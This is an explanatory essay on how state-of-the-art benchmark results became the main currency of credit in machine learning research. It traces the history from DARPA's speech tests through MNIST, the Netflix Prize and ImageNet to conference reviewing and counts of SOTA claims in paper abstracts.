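# State-of-the-art benchmark results as the measure of credit in machine learning research

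## What is a state-of-the-art result, and what kind of credit does it earn?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Researchers compare methods mainly by running them on shared tests called benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed task with a dataset, a scoring rule and a test set of examples that researchers keep out of training and use only for scoring. The best score reported so far on a benchmark is the state of the art, or SOTA. A result that beats it is a record, and the phrase "state-of-the-art results" in a paper's abstract nearly always refers to records.

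Records carry weight because even people who don't know the work can recognise one at a glance. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) borrow the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the field's habit of justifying a new algorithm largely by whether it outperforms the state of the art. An author whose algorithm does so can expect credit, which here means the rewards a research community gives for a contribution, such as acceptance, citations, prizes and jobs. Credit is different from importance, which is how much a result changes what other people can understand or do. People in the field have long argued over how closely the credit for records follows their importance.

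### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and test examples, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks methods by score. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has all four in a simple form. The problem is to identify the digit in an image. The dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square.

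Splitting data into training and test sets takes care. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) recounts that the original training digits came from US Census Bureau employees and the original test digits from high-school students. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups and split them again, so the training and test sets now contain the same kind of handwriting.

The metric turns a model's answers into one number. For a model $f$ and a test set $D_e$ of images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the test error is

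$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a single answer. On MNIST the penalty is 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one, so the sum counts mistakes and the division turns the count into a share. An error of 0.8% is 80 misread digits out of 10,000.

Researchers want to know how well the model would do on digits outside its training data. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions under which the test error estimates this: nobody has trained on the test data, the examples are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them. Even then, the result is specific to its dataset. Barocas and colleagues point out that a sentence like "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" cannot be true or false unless it names a dataset, because the figure would change with the images.

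Leaderboards range from homemade to very public. Yann LeCun, who helped create MNIST, kept an informal leaderboard for it on his personal website. MMLU, a more recent benchmark, tests language models on 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, technology executives recite their companies' MMLU scores to shareholders.

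Most researchers see these numbers in the results table of a paper. Barocas and colleagues reproduce LeCun's ranking as it stood on 2 February 1999. Part of it appears below, laid out as it would be in a paper, with the best score in bold.

| Method | Test error (%) | Misread digits in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0 | 1,200 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 5.0 | 500 |
| Two-layer neural network, 300 hidden units | 4.7 | 470 |
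| Virtual support vector machine, distortions | 0.8 | 80 |
| LeNet-5, no distortions | 0.95 | 95 |
| LeNet-5, huge distortions | 0.85 | 85 |
| LeNet-5, distortions | 0.8 | 80 |
| Boosted LeNet-4, distortions | **0.7** | **70** |

The upper four rows are baselines, the existing methods that authors compare a new one against. The linear classifier is a weak baseline that mostly shows how hard the task is, while the support vector machine is a serious rival. The LeNet rows are the work of LeCun's own group, with several variants so that a reader can see what each ingredient adds. "Distortions", for instance, means the group also trained the network on artificially warped copies of the digits, which took LeNet-5 from 95 mistakes to 80. The bold figure is in the group's own part of the table and is ten mistakes better than the best rival, which a hurried reviewer can see in seconds. A present-day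 table usually has a column for each of several benchmarks and puts the authors' method in the last row, often under the name "Ours". The authors pick the columns and the baselines, and they often run the baselines themselves.

### How machine learning publishes

Machine learning researchers earn credit mainly through papers at yearly conferences, rather than through journal articles as in most sciences. The three conferences that cover the whole field are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). CVPR is the equivalent for computer vision and ACL for language. Journals take papers all year round but publish fewer of them. NeurIPS (2026) included 88 journal papers at its December meeting, where conference papers number in the thousands.

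Conference deadlines set the pace of research. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) listed 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September as the decision date. Authors whose papers were rejected could revise them and submit to ICML by its next deadline, 22 January (Huang, Mairal and colleagues, *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*).

A handful of other researchers read each paper between the submission deadline and the decision. NeurIPS (2026), in its handbook for authors and reviewers, limits the main text to nine pages and hides the names of authors and reviewers from each other. Reviewers write comments and give scores, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, considers the exchange and recommends a decision. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each accepted roughly one submission in four. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, or about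 four reviews per paper. It accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27% of all submissions but 39% of those that stayed in until a decision. Authors had withdrawn about 5,000 papers, and the organisers had rejected several hundred more on procedural or content grounds. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, and *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports 5,290 acceptances from 21,575 submissions to the main track.

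Few people wait for the review decision before reading a paper. Authors commonly post a preprint, a public version that no reviewer has approved, at about the time they submit. NeurIPS allows this, partly so that authors can have a public date on their work, which matters when they are competing for a record. The conference generally treats papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as "contemporaneous" with its May submissions, and tells reviewers not to reject a submission because of a comparison with one of them. In effect, the score a submission has to beat is set about two months before the deadline.

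The value of acceptance to a student or researcher is hard to express in money. Doctoral students in the field commonly build their theses out of conference papers, and applicants for research jobs list their papers by venue. Institutions also count accepted papers. MCML (2026), a machine learning centre in Munich, announced 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, 94 in the main conference and 16 in its workshops. Accepted papers also earn different grades of credit. In *NeurIPS 2026*, the European research network ELLIS sorts its members' 1,168 accepted submissions into 23 talks, 52 "spotlights" and 1,093 posters, and treats the showing as a sign of "individual excellence".

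Better evidence that conference acceptance matters comes from what people will do to get it. During the reviewing for ICLR 2026, somebody exploited a flaw in the website that hosts the process and released the names of authors and reviewers for a large share of the submissions. Reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment began at once, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. ICLR restored every score to what it was before the discussion and assigned new area chairs. Conferences also rely on the value of acceptance to discipline reviewers. NeurIPS reserves the right to reject the papers of reviewers who grossly neglect their reviewing.

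### A higher score, a new idea, importance

NeurIPS reviewers rate a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality separately, each from 1 to 4. They do not rate its benchmark rank, so a state-of-the-art result counts as evidence for the other ratings. When reviewers use a result this way, they can easily confuse reporting a higher score, containing a new idea and being important.

Sometimes a paper has all three. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in the yearly competition based on it, programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network now known as AlexNet. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The team had worked out how to train a very large network on graphics processors and how to keep it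 from merely memorising its training images, though networks of this general type, such as LeNet-5, already existed. The result was also important. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it as a turning point that sped the spread of such networks through vision, speech and language research.

A higher score can also teach researchers very little. In the MNIST table, LeNet-5 makes 85 mistakes when trained with "huge" distortions and 80 with ordinary ones. Only a training setting differs, yet if the state of the art had been 82 mistakes that year, that setting would have decided whether LeNet-5 held the record. The difference of five mistakes is also within chance variation, since a model with a true error rate of 0.8% would misread 80 digits in a fresh test of 10,000, give or take about nine. Researchers call the adjustment of such settings tuning. It is a normal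 and necessary part of the work, but a results table doesn't show how much of a gain came from it.

The discovery of adversarial examples in 2013 is the opposite case. Christian Szegedy and colleagues took image classifiers that already worked well and looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make the classifier $f$ give a wrong label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l$$

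The changes to the images were too slight for a person to see, yet the classifier would confidently name the wrong object. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some that the team had trained on different data. The paper set no record, and the team was not trying to set one. But it changed how people understood the models that did hold records, because it showed that a network could score very well on a test set and still fail on images that looked identical to the ones it got right. A line of research on attacks and defences followed.

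Reviewers can find it hard to judge papers that introduce a new approach without state-of-the-art results. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper explicitly did not claim that its samples were better than those from existing methods, and one reviewer thought it was perhaps not yet strong enough for the conference. It was accepted and became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. NeurIPS now warns its area chairs that new approaches "can't initially yield state-of-the-art competitive results". The warning is reasonable, and it suggests that reviewers still expect such results.

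An old idea can also become important because of a benchmark score. Between 2006 and 2009, the film-rental company Netflix ran a contest with a $1 million prize for predicting customers' ratings. Barocas and colleagues note that researchers had already proposed one technique used for this, matrix factorisation, for search by 1990 and for films by 1998. The contest's leaderboard provided the first clear evidence that it beat the usual methods, so in this case the comparison was a large part of the contribution. People commonly credit the contest with discovering how well the technique works for recommendations.

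### Formal and organic evaluation

Koch and Peterson (2024) distinguish two kinds of judgement in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a sociological history of AI research. One is formal evaluation, in which one or a few values, such as accuracy, are chosen in advance along with a standard way to measure them. It requires a central authority to set the standard, but it produces results quickly and outsiders can understand them. Largely for that reason, the US defence research agency DARPA pushed the field to adopt it from the 1980s.

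Organic evaluation has no central authority and no single measure. Three to five peers decide whether a paper deserves publication, and then the field decides what it is worth by building on it or ignoring it. People weigh novelty, robustness, cost, usefulness and much else, with no agreed way to trade one against another. The process can take years, and early enthusiasm often fades as others try to use the result. But it is the only way to see whether a result is important, in the sense of changing what others can do. In 2013, for example, no table could have shown the importance of adversarial examples.

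Koch and Peterson hold that most sciences judge significance organically, while AI research relies mostly on formal demonstrations of performance. This slightly oversimplifies the conferences, where human reviewers still write opinions on originality and significance. But those reviewers must decide from a few pages within a few weeks, before the slower part of organic evaluation has happened. A state-of-the-art result is the only evidence they have that looks complete. Lotfi and colleagues, who want the field to protect other kinds of work, even call success on common tasks "the default currency of legitimacy".

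A machine can also read a formal score. A research agent is an AI system that proposes changes to a method, writes the code, runs the experiments and acts on the results with little human help. It can compute a benchmark score itself after each attempt, but the field judges a result's importance long after the run is over, if at all.

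## How did winning benchmarks become the route to publication?

The practice began as a condition for research money. In the mid-1980s, American defence officials wanted to fund speech recognition again after a long period in which it had embarrassed its backers. To protect themselves, they required every group to take a standard test. The tests helped to settle an argument between rival methods, and researchers came to like having a number to improve. Over the next thirty years, the practice spread through the rest of machine learning, and from funders to peer reviewers.

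### John Pierce's letter

In 1966, John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, chaired a committee that told the National Academy of Sciences that machine translation did not work very well. Funders withdrew their support in response. Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, a talk on the history of the field, says that American funding for machine translation then fell to zero for more than twenty years.

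Pierce was much ruder about speech recognition. In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, he wrote that most people who worked on it behaved "not like scientists, but like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He thought a general dictation machine would need a native speaker's knowledge of English, which no machine had. He also called the research "an experience, not an experiment", because typically someone built an elaborate system, it did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything the next person could use.

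DARPA tried once more, from 1972 to 1975, with programs that were supposed to understand what a speaker meant, and then cut off the money. By Liberman's account, the US government funded no more research on speech recognition or machine translation until 1986.

Other parts of AI were still well funded, with little measurement of any kind. According to Koch and Peterson, DARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963 and then sent two or three million dollars a year to a few elite groups, with few conditions. Senior academics interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study of language research, remembered this as "patient money". The officials in charge often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they looked for clues in the "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" of the researchers presenting it. When the market for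 AI products collapsed in the late 1980s, the field had few results that could persuade sceptics to keep funding it.

Bell Labs, where Pierce worked, had already produced a better way of checking claims. Around 1960, according to Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024), Bill Highleyman, who worked on reading handwriting by computer, and a colleague there asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits. They put the 1,800 characters on punch cards and tried other groups' methods on them. One method, whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, got 19.6% of the characters right. One of those inventors, Woody Bledsoe, later trained his program on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten, which is probably the first documented split between training and test data.

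Highleyman offered to send the cards to anyone who would pay for copying and shipping, and several laboratories asked for them. He called the collection an "unintended, incomplete" and temporary standard. It gave people in one small field a fair way to compare methods, but no one had to use it to get a grant.

### The DARPA tests

In 1985 Allen Sears, who managed speech recognition at DARPA on a small budget, proposed what Koch and Peterson describe as a competition. Each group would build a program to transcribe speech, and DARPA would score the programs on recordings that none of the groups had heard. The group with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every group would have to tell the others how its program worked.

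This arrangement, in which groups compete on the same data, task and metric, became known as the common task framework. In the mature version that Liberman describes, researchers helped write a detailed evaluation plan, and every group received the same training data. A neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote the scoring software and held back the test data. Each part addressed one of Pierce's complaints. Outside scoring made it hard to win support for a system through charm, and because groups had to disclose their methods, others could learn even from a failed attempt.

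Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the idea. Liberman gives it to Charles Wayne, who came to DARPA from the National Security Agency, while Koch and Peterson say Sears had the idea and Wayne organised the first competition in 1987. A biographical article, *Charles Lynn Wayne*, has him joining DARPA only in 1988. The short history in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds Fred Jelinek of IBM, who promoted a similar scheme from the mid-1980s. Whoever had the idea first, it spread once DARPA's money depended on it.

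Two teams took part in the first round. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University had a system based on rules, which experts wrote to capture what they knew about sounds and language. BBN, a company in Massachusetts, used a hidden Markov model. This treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the successive parts of each sound, and each state produces certain noises with certain probabilities. The program learns the probabilities from transcribed recordings. Given a new recording $A$, it looks for the word sequence

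$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

where $P(W)$ is the chance that somebody would say those words in that order, and $P(A \mid W)$ is the chance that saying them would produce that recording. Nobody has to explain to the program what a vowel is. According to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, theoretically minded linguists had dismissed the approach as "dumb engineering".

BBN won narrowly, to general surprise. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical approach won clearly. Koch and Peterson think this was when the test became more than a way for funders to put pressure on researchers. Everybody knew that counting correct words was crude, since it treated trivial and crucial words alike, but it had given researchers an answer to a question that years of debate had left open.

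Judging by the surviving documents, the narrow win seems much less solid than the clear one. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, set out the rules for the government's standards bureau, soon to become NIST. The organisers cut the planned test from 1,200 sentences to 100, partly because the programs were slow. In live sessions with a speaker in the room, the programs processed three to five sentences in half an hour.

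There were also two different sets of 100 sentences. One had four speakers, for programs that had already trained on those people's voices, and the other had ten speakers, for programs meant to work with anyone. BBN reported results on the first set and Carnegie Mellon on the second, which was the harder job. Each team could use its own scoring software, so long as it reported the share of spoken words that its program had recognised:

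$$\text{words correct (\%)} = 100 \times \frac{N - S - D}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words spoken, $S$ is the number the program replaced with a wrong word, and $D$ is the number it missed. Extra words the program added did not lower this score, and teams could choose whether to report them. With about 830 words in each set, a lead of one percentage point meant getting about eight more words right.

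The test data was not entirely secret either. All the sentences came from a list of 2,200 that both teams had, and some of the programs' grammars had been fitted to the whole list. Pallett's rules forbade teams to tune their programs by running them repeatedly on the test recordings, but allowed so many exceptions for experiments that, as he acknowledged, the recordings would be of limited use afterwards. If these are the tests that Koch and Peterson's interviewees remembered as a close contest, that contest could not have shown which approach was better. The case for statistical methods rests on the larger and more decisive round in 1988 and the years of progress that followed.

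### From an exam to a habit

Many people disliked the new regime. Sceptics of speech recognition borrowed a line from Pierce's letter and said you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure. Researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade, with somebody telling them exactly what to do and then testing them over and over.

Liberman recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year "began testing themselves every hour". He thinks they changed their minds because the scoring was automatic and the software was public. A researcher could alter a program, run it on practice data, keep the change if the score went up, and start again. Before this, a researcher might have had to wait for a demonstration or a rival's opinion to find out whether an idea worked.

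Liberman compares the work to gambling. Speech is ambiguous, so a program has to bet on what was said, and its maker learns from the score how the bets turned out. He calls repeated rounds of training and testing "addictive". The wins were usually small, and he says a 1% improvement was a reason to open the champagne. But they added up, because each group could start from the methods that the others had disclosed. An abstract for a talk at the 2011 annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) describes the scheme as "an attempt to ensure against fraud" that turned into a very good way for researchers to communicate.

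Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, tries to explain this reversal, in which a form of discipline became a source of motivation. He starts from the historian Theodore Porter's observation that experts tend to adopt numerical standards when outsiders distrust them, as the US Army Corps of Engineers did with cost-benefit analysis. The DARPA tests fit this pattern. He thinks the later shift to motivation came largely from quick, unambiguous feedback. A shared score also let people with incompatible theories of language work on the same problem, because they now had to agree only on which program made fewer mistakes.

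Campolo is less trusting of researchers than Liberman is. He doubts that they took the rule about locking away the test set very seriously, and says that they often trained on it. His article is a short commentary that offers hypotheses, and its evidence for the habit-forming loop is mostly the recollection of Liberman, an enthusiast who took part in the events. But Liberman also reports that many groups joined the evaluations without any DARPA funding, which strongly supports his account. Those groups must have wanted something other than the grant, such as the data, the company of other researchers or the contest itself.

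Pressure from funders continued. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, one researcher recalls that DARPA grants used to support crazy ideas that might be a breakthrough. Under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, the attitude was "show me the metrics". Funding therefore gave even researchers who didn't care about leaderboards a good reason to produce numbers.

### From grants to papers

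According to Liberman, none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing used a published dataset or a formal metric, while all 274 at the main computational linguistics conference in 2010 did. The comparison is loose because these were different kinds of meeting, but Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, also recall that evaluation sections were unusual in language papers in the early 1990s and had become the norm ten years later.

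Kenneth Church helped bring this about. He belonged to a group that started its own workshop in 1993 to make a place for data-driven work in a field that theorists dominated. His description of how reviewing used to work helps explain why numbers appealed to people. Computational linguistics had rival schools, he recalled, and reviewers gave high marks to papers from their own school and low marks to the rest. In information retrieval, the study of search, researchers had used shared tests since the 1960s, and reviewers favored papers that reported good results, no matter who had written them.

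So a young author from the wrong school had every reason to welcome benchmarks, because a hostile reviewer would find a record result hard to dismiss. Church came to think that the change had gone too far, and that reviewers now paid more attention to numbers than to insight. He wrote that his group had only wanted a seat at the table, but "now there is no longer much room for anything else".

Machine learning outside speech and language also came to rely on benchmarks, but by a different route. In the late 1980s David Aha, then a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine, put the UCI repository, a collection of datasets, online for anyone to download. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, places the repository and DARPA's speech data at the start of a period in which datasets and benchmarks became nearly the same thing. The repository had no referee or deadline,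 so authors downloaded the data, ran their own tests and put the results in a table, much as they do now.

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, combined the two traditions. Researchers at Bell Labs took images from NIST, which refereed DARPA's contests, and reworked them into a public test that anyone could run at home. Freiesleben and Zezulka call it a proving ground for new techniques. A group could show within a day or so that its new kind of classifier deserved attention, without a government contract or an invitation.

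### Prizes, ImageNet and the top of the table

Companies began to run their own contests, and some sponsored competitions at academic conferences, such as the KDD Cup in data mining. By the 2000s, companies rivalled DARPA and NIST as organisers. In the most famous contest, the Netflix Prize, Netflix released 100 million film ratings from 480,189 customers, withheld others for scoring, and asked entrants to improve on its own predictions by 10%. Orr and Kang count about 40,000 teams, which included professors, doctoral students and hobbyists. A public leaderboard showed how close each team was to the target, and competitors kept refreshing the page in the last hours.

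The entry that won the Netflix Prize in 2009 combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used it. Its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. The company had also started streaming films, so it could see what customers watched and cared less about their star ratings. The competition still made its winners famous, so a record could evidently earn a great deal of credit even when the sponsor had no use for the program that set it.

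The ImageNet competition of 2012 persuaded many more people that a benchmark could reveal something important. ImageNet's makers had paid large numbers of online workers to label photographs, and provided about 1.3 million labeled photographs, far more than academic researchers were used to. AlexNet won by almost 11 percentage points, yet Koch and Peterson stress that little of its design was new. It closely resembled a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but had about 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's.

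Most researchers had lost interest in neural networks by then, because they were slow and awkward to train and other methods did about as well. Some people interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* partly blame the benchmarks for this, since funders would not support ideas that scored badly at first. In 2012 the same insistence on scores helped neural networks. A gap that large on a test that everybody accepted was very hard to explain away, whereas researchers could have argued for years about whether the networks were respectable.

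Koch and Peterson counted papers and found that research on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while work on the main alternatives stayed flat. They argue that benchmarking helped narrow the field to a single approach. The rewards for success also grew. Google recruited Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three authors, and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start its AI laboratory. A doctoral student could now see that a good benchmark result might lead to a very well-paid job.

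Language researchers soon had a central leaderboard too. GLUE, released in 2018, bundled nine tests of language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Entrants sent their programs' answers to a server that held the correct ones, so the withheld test set of the DARPA days returned without the officials. The server gave each model a single score, the plain average of its scores $s_k$ on the nine tasks:

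$$\text{GLUE score} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9} s_k$$

GLUE averages a model's scores on nine tasks into one number, a choice Campolo calls somewhat arbitrary. A model could gain a point overall by doing slightly better on every task, or by gaining nine points on one task and nothing on the other eight. But a contest needs a winner, and a single score made it possible to rank one model first. Models improved so fast that GLUE's creators released a harder version, SuperGLUE, the year after GLUE came out.

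By then there were too many leaderboards for anyone to follow. Papers with Code, a website that started in 2018, gathered them in one place and linked each score to its paper and software. Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, counted more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards in a blog post cited by Coursera, the online education company. Authors could look up the score to beat, and reviewers could check a claimed record in a minute or two. The site made "state of the art" close to an official title, at least for the tasks it covered.

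Meta acquired Papers with Code and closed it in July 2025. CodeSOTA, a site that hopes to replace it, gives the dates as 24 and 25 July in *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. The old data is still available, but the live tables are gone. An employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has since begun a revival. He explained in *Reviving Papers with Code*, posted in 2026 under the name nielz_r, that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and he checks the results himself.

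### Did records replace theory?

Koch and Peterson argue that state-of-the-art results gradually "supplanted theoretical novelty as the necessary (albeit, not sufficient) criterion" for acceptance at the major machine learning conferences. By their account, a paper without a record result would struggle to get in however original its theory, though reviewers could still reject a paper that had one.

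Authors stopped having to show some kinds of evidence that had once counted in their favor. Early papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that learned from little data. Pat Langley, the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, encouraged that sort of evidence. Tables that report only final accuracy have largely replaced learning curves. In the 1990s and 2000s, authors could also earn respect through theory, by proving limits on how many errors a method would make, or how much data and computing it would need.

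When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award at NeurIPS in 2017 for a 2007 paper, they recalled the conference's "rigor police", who had kept them honest about their mathematics at the time, and compared the deep learning of 2017 to alchemy. LeCun was furious, and replied that sticking to methods because they come with a theory, while ignoring others that work better, was like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. He had a strong case, since the available theory explained little about why large networks worked. But a reviewer who can't use theory to judge which of two networks is better has little to go on except the benchmark score.

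A later version of Koch and Peterson's paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, centres its explanation on how benchmarks and large neural networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which the networks were unusually good at. The networks were also hard to understand, and therefore harder to judge in other ways, so the field relied on benchmarks even more. This is more convincing than the idea that DARPA simply imposed its values on everyone, because it explains why reliance on benchmarks grew after the government had lost most of its influence.

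For the research behind these claims, Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA and NIST officials who introduced the tests, scientists from BBN and Bell Labs, and critics of deep learning. They read the papers of Edward Feigenbaum, a leading figure in early AI, and decades of editorials. They also analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues.

Koch and Peterson searched the papers for words associated with five approaches to AI and estimated how often researchers published on each. Their analysis shows which approaches became more or less common, but it cannot show what reviewers required, because it does not track whether a paper claimed a state-of-the-art result and includes no rejected submissions. It also leaves out ICLR. The claim about acceptance therefore rests on what people remember and on a reading of the literature, and Koch and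 Peterson do not say when the change happened.

Reviewers probably came to expect a record benchmark result from papers that proposed a new method for a task that already had a benchmark. Church and Hestness support this with a firsthand account from language research. A record was not required for every paper, since the paper on generative adversarial networks got into NeurIPS without one and the conferences have always published some pure theory. Church and Hestness also remark that NeurIPS was mostly theoretical until a few years before 2019, so different parts of the field probably changed at quite different times.

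Orr and Kang present much of this history as the growth of a sport, by which they mean people competing for recognition under standard rules. They say Highleyman's punch cards created a community, DARPA standardised the rules, and the Netflix Prize added open competition. But they chose these episodes for being striking, and the episodes are two decades apart, so the sequence does not show that one led to another. The order is also slightly too simple, since Koch and Peterson report that DARPA's teams were already competing for a grant in 1987.

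The two accounts differ most over who wanted the contests. Koch and Peterson emphasize the funders, first the government and later the technology companies. Orr and Kang give more weight to researchers' own wish to compare themselves with one another. Highleyman's case is good evidence for this, because laboratories asked for his cards without being required to use them. Both motives mattered in speech recognition, where DARPA's money got researchers to take the first tests, and many seem to have continued because they enjoyed seeing their scores rise.

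## How much does a state-of-the-art result help an author?

Many accepted papers advertise a state-of-the-art result. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) searched for "state-of-the-art", "SOTA" and similar spellings in the abstracts of papers accepted at ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS, CVPR, ACL and AAAI (a large conference covering all of artificial intelligence). In 2025, 5,974 of 20,610 abstracts (29%) contained the phrase. The table gives the percentage for each conference and year.

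| Conference | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 22 | 21 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| ICLR | 29 | 29 | 30 | 28 | 24 |
| NeurIPS | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 28 |
| AAAI | 37 | 39 | 39 | 40 | 36 |
| CVPR | 53 | 52 | 46 | 42 | 41 |
| ACL | 33 | 30 | 28 | 21 | 20 |

The share of abstracts with the phrase fell steeply at CVPR, from 53% to 41%, and at ACL, from 33% to 20%. It fell a little at ICLR, rose a little at NeurIPS and hardly moved at ICML and AAAI. Across all six conferences it fell from 33% to 29%, but the conferences grew so fast that the number of these abstracts still doubled, from 2,863 to 5,974. Oh does not explain the falls. A smaller share of vision and language papers may have proposed new methods for old tasks, or authors may have switched to other wording.

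The search also counts mentions, which are not always claims. It would match an abstract reporting that state-of-the-art models fail at some simple task, but miss one that says "our model achieves the best performance". Oh thinks the missed claims make the count too low, but the false matches raise it.

Even so, roughly three quarters of accepted abstracts at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS don't use the phrase. Some of those papers probably report a record in a results table but not in the abstract. Still, Koch and Peterson's view that a record became necessary for acceptance seems too strong for these conferences today, though it is more plausible for CVPR in 2021.

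### What the rejected papers would add

Oh counted only accepted papers, so the figures can't show whether the phrase helped anyone get in. That depends on how often it appears in rejected papers too. If a conference accepts a share $a$ of its submissions, and the phrase appears in a share $s$ of accepted abstracts and a share $r$ of rejected ones, then a paper with the phrase has this chance of acceptance:

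$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{phrase}) = \frac{a\,s}{a\,s + (1-a)\,r}$$

NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, and 27.7% of the abstracts it accepted in 2025 contained the phrase. The values of $r$ below are invented to show how much depends on the missing number.

| Rejected abstracts with the phrase (invented) | Chance of acceptance with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 38% | 22% |
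| 27.7% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 19% | 29% |

It is quite possible that rejected papers use the phrase more, since the author of a weak paper has every reason to boast.

Researchers could use ICLR submissions to measure how much claiming a state-of-the-art result affects a paper's chance of acceptance, because ICLR publishes rejected submissions along with their reviews. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) assembled 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 with their final decisions. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a difference of five percentage points in acceptance would take about 1,400 papers that claim a state-of-the-art result and as many that don't, and ICLR has plenty of both.

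Simply comparing authors who set records with those who don't would be misleading, because authors who set records also have other advantages. They may have more computing power, for example, or more practice at writing papers. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) found that ICLR 2022 accepted papers more often when at least one author had published there before or was on a list of leading computer scientists.

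Researchers can reduce confounding by matching each paper that has a given feature with a similar one that lacks it. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) did this for a characteristic of the authors, using ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022. ICLR accepted 53.1% of the 1,051 papers with the characteristic and 51.2% of the 4,262 without it. When the comparison group was matched on factors such as year and reviewers' ratings, its acceptance rate was 55.4%, so a small apparent advantage became a small disadvantage.

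The same design would work for record claims, but it should not compare only papers with equal ratings. A record presumably helps a paper because reviewers rate it higher, so holding ratings equal would remove most of the effect.

### Why a tired reviewer asks whether a paper beats the best

Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, argue that conferences give reviewers an impossible job. Reviewers have to help pick roughly the best quarter of submissions, yet the papers near the cut-off are nearly equal in merit. One hypothesis is that a paper's merit is proportional to $1/k$, where $k$ is its rank. If so, at a conference that accepts 250 of 1,000 submissions, the last paper accepted is only 0.4% better than the first one rejected.

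These papers also have different faults. Rogers and Augenstein describe a 2006 networking conference that assigned up to nine extra reviewers to papers that had divided opinion. The reviewers had to decide, for instance, whether an incomplete evaluation was worse than a narrow application, and they reportedly found such comparisons maddening.

Reviewers are unpaid and usually finish a review in a few hours. Rogers and Augenstein think they do what people generally do with a hard question, which is to unconsciously answer an easier one. Reviewers have no agreed answer to "How good is this paper?", but they can quickly see from the results table whether it beats the state of the art.

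Rogers and Augenstein accept that an engineering paper should improve on earlier methods. They object that reviewers look for improvement only in predictive performance, when a method might instead need less data or computing power, or be easier to interpret. They also complain that authors who must compare their methods with the latest record find their experiments out of date by the time they submit.

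A state-of-the-art result is only one of about a dozen shortcuts on their list. Reviewers also mark papers down for clumsy English, unfashionable topics, simple methods and experiments on languages other than English, and they trust work from famous laboratories. Some of these shortcuts can offset the benefit of a state-of-the-art result. For instance, if a simple method achieves one, reviewers may still think its authors did too little.

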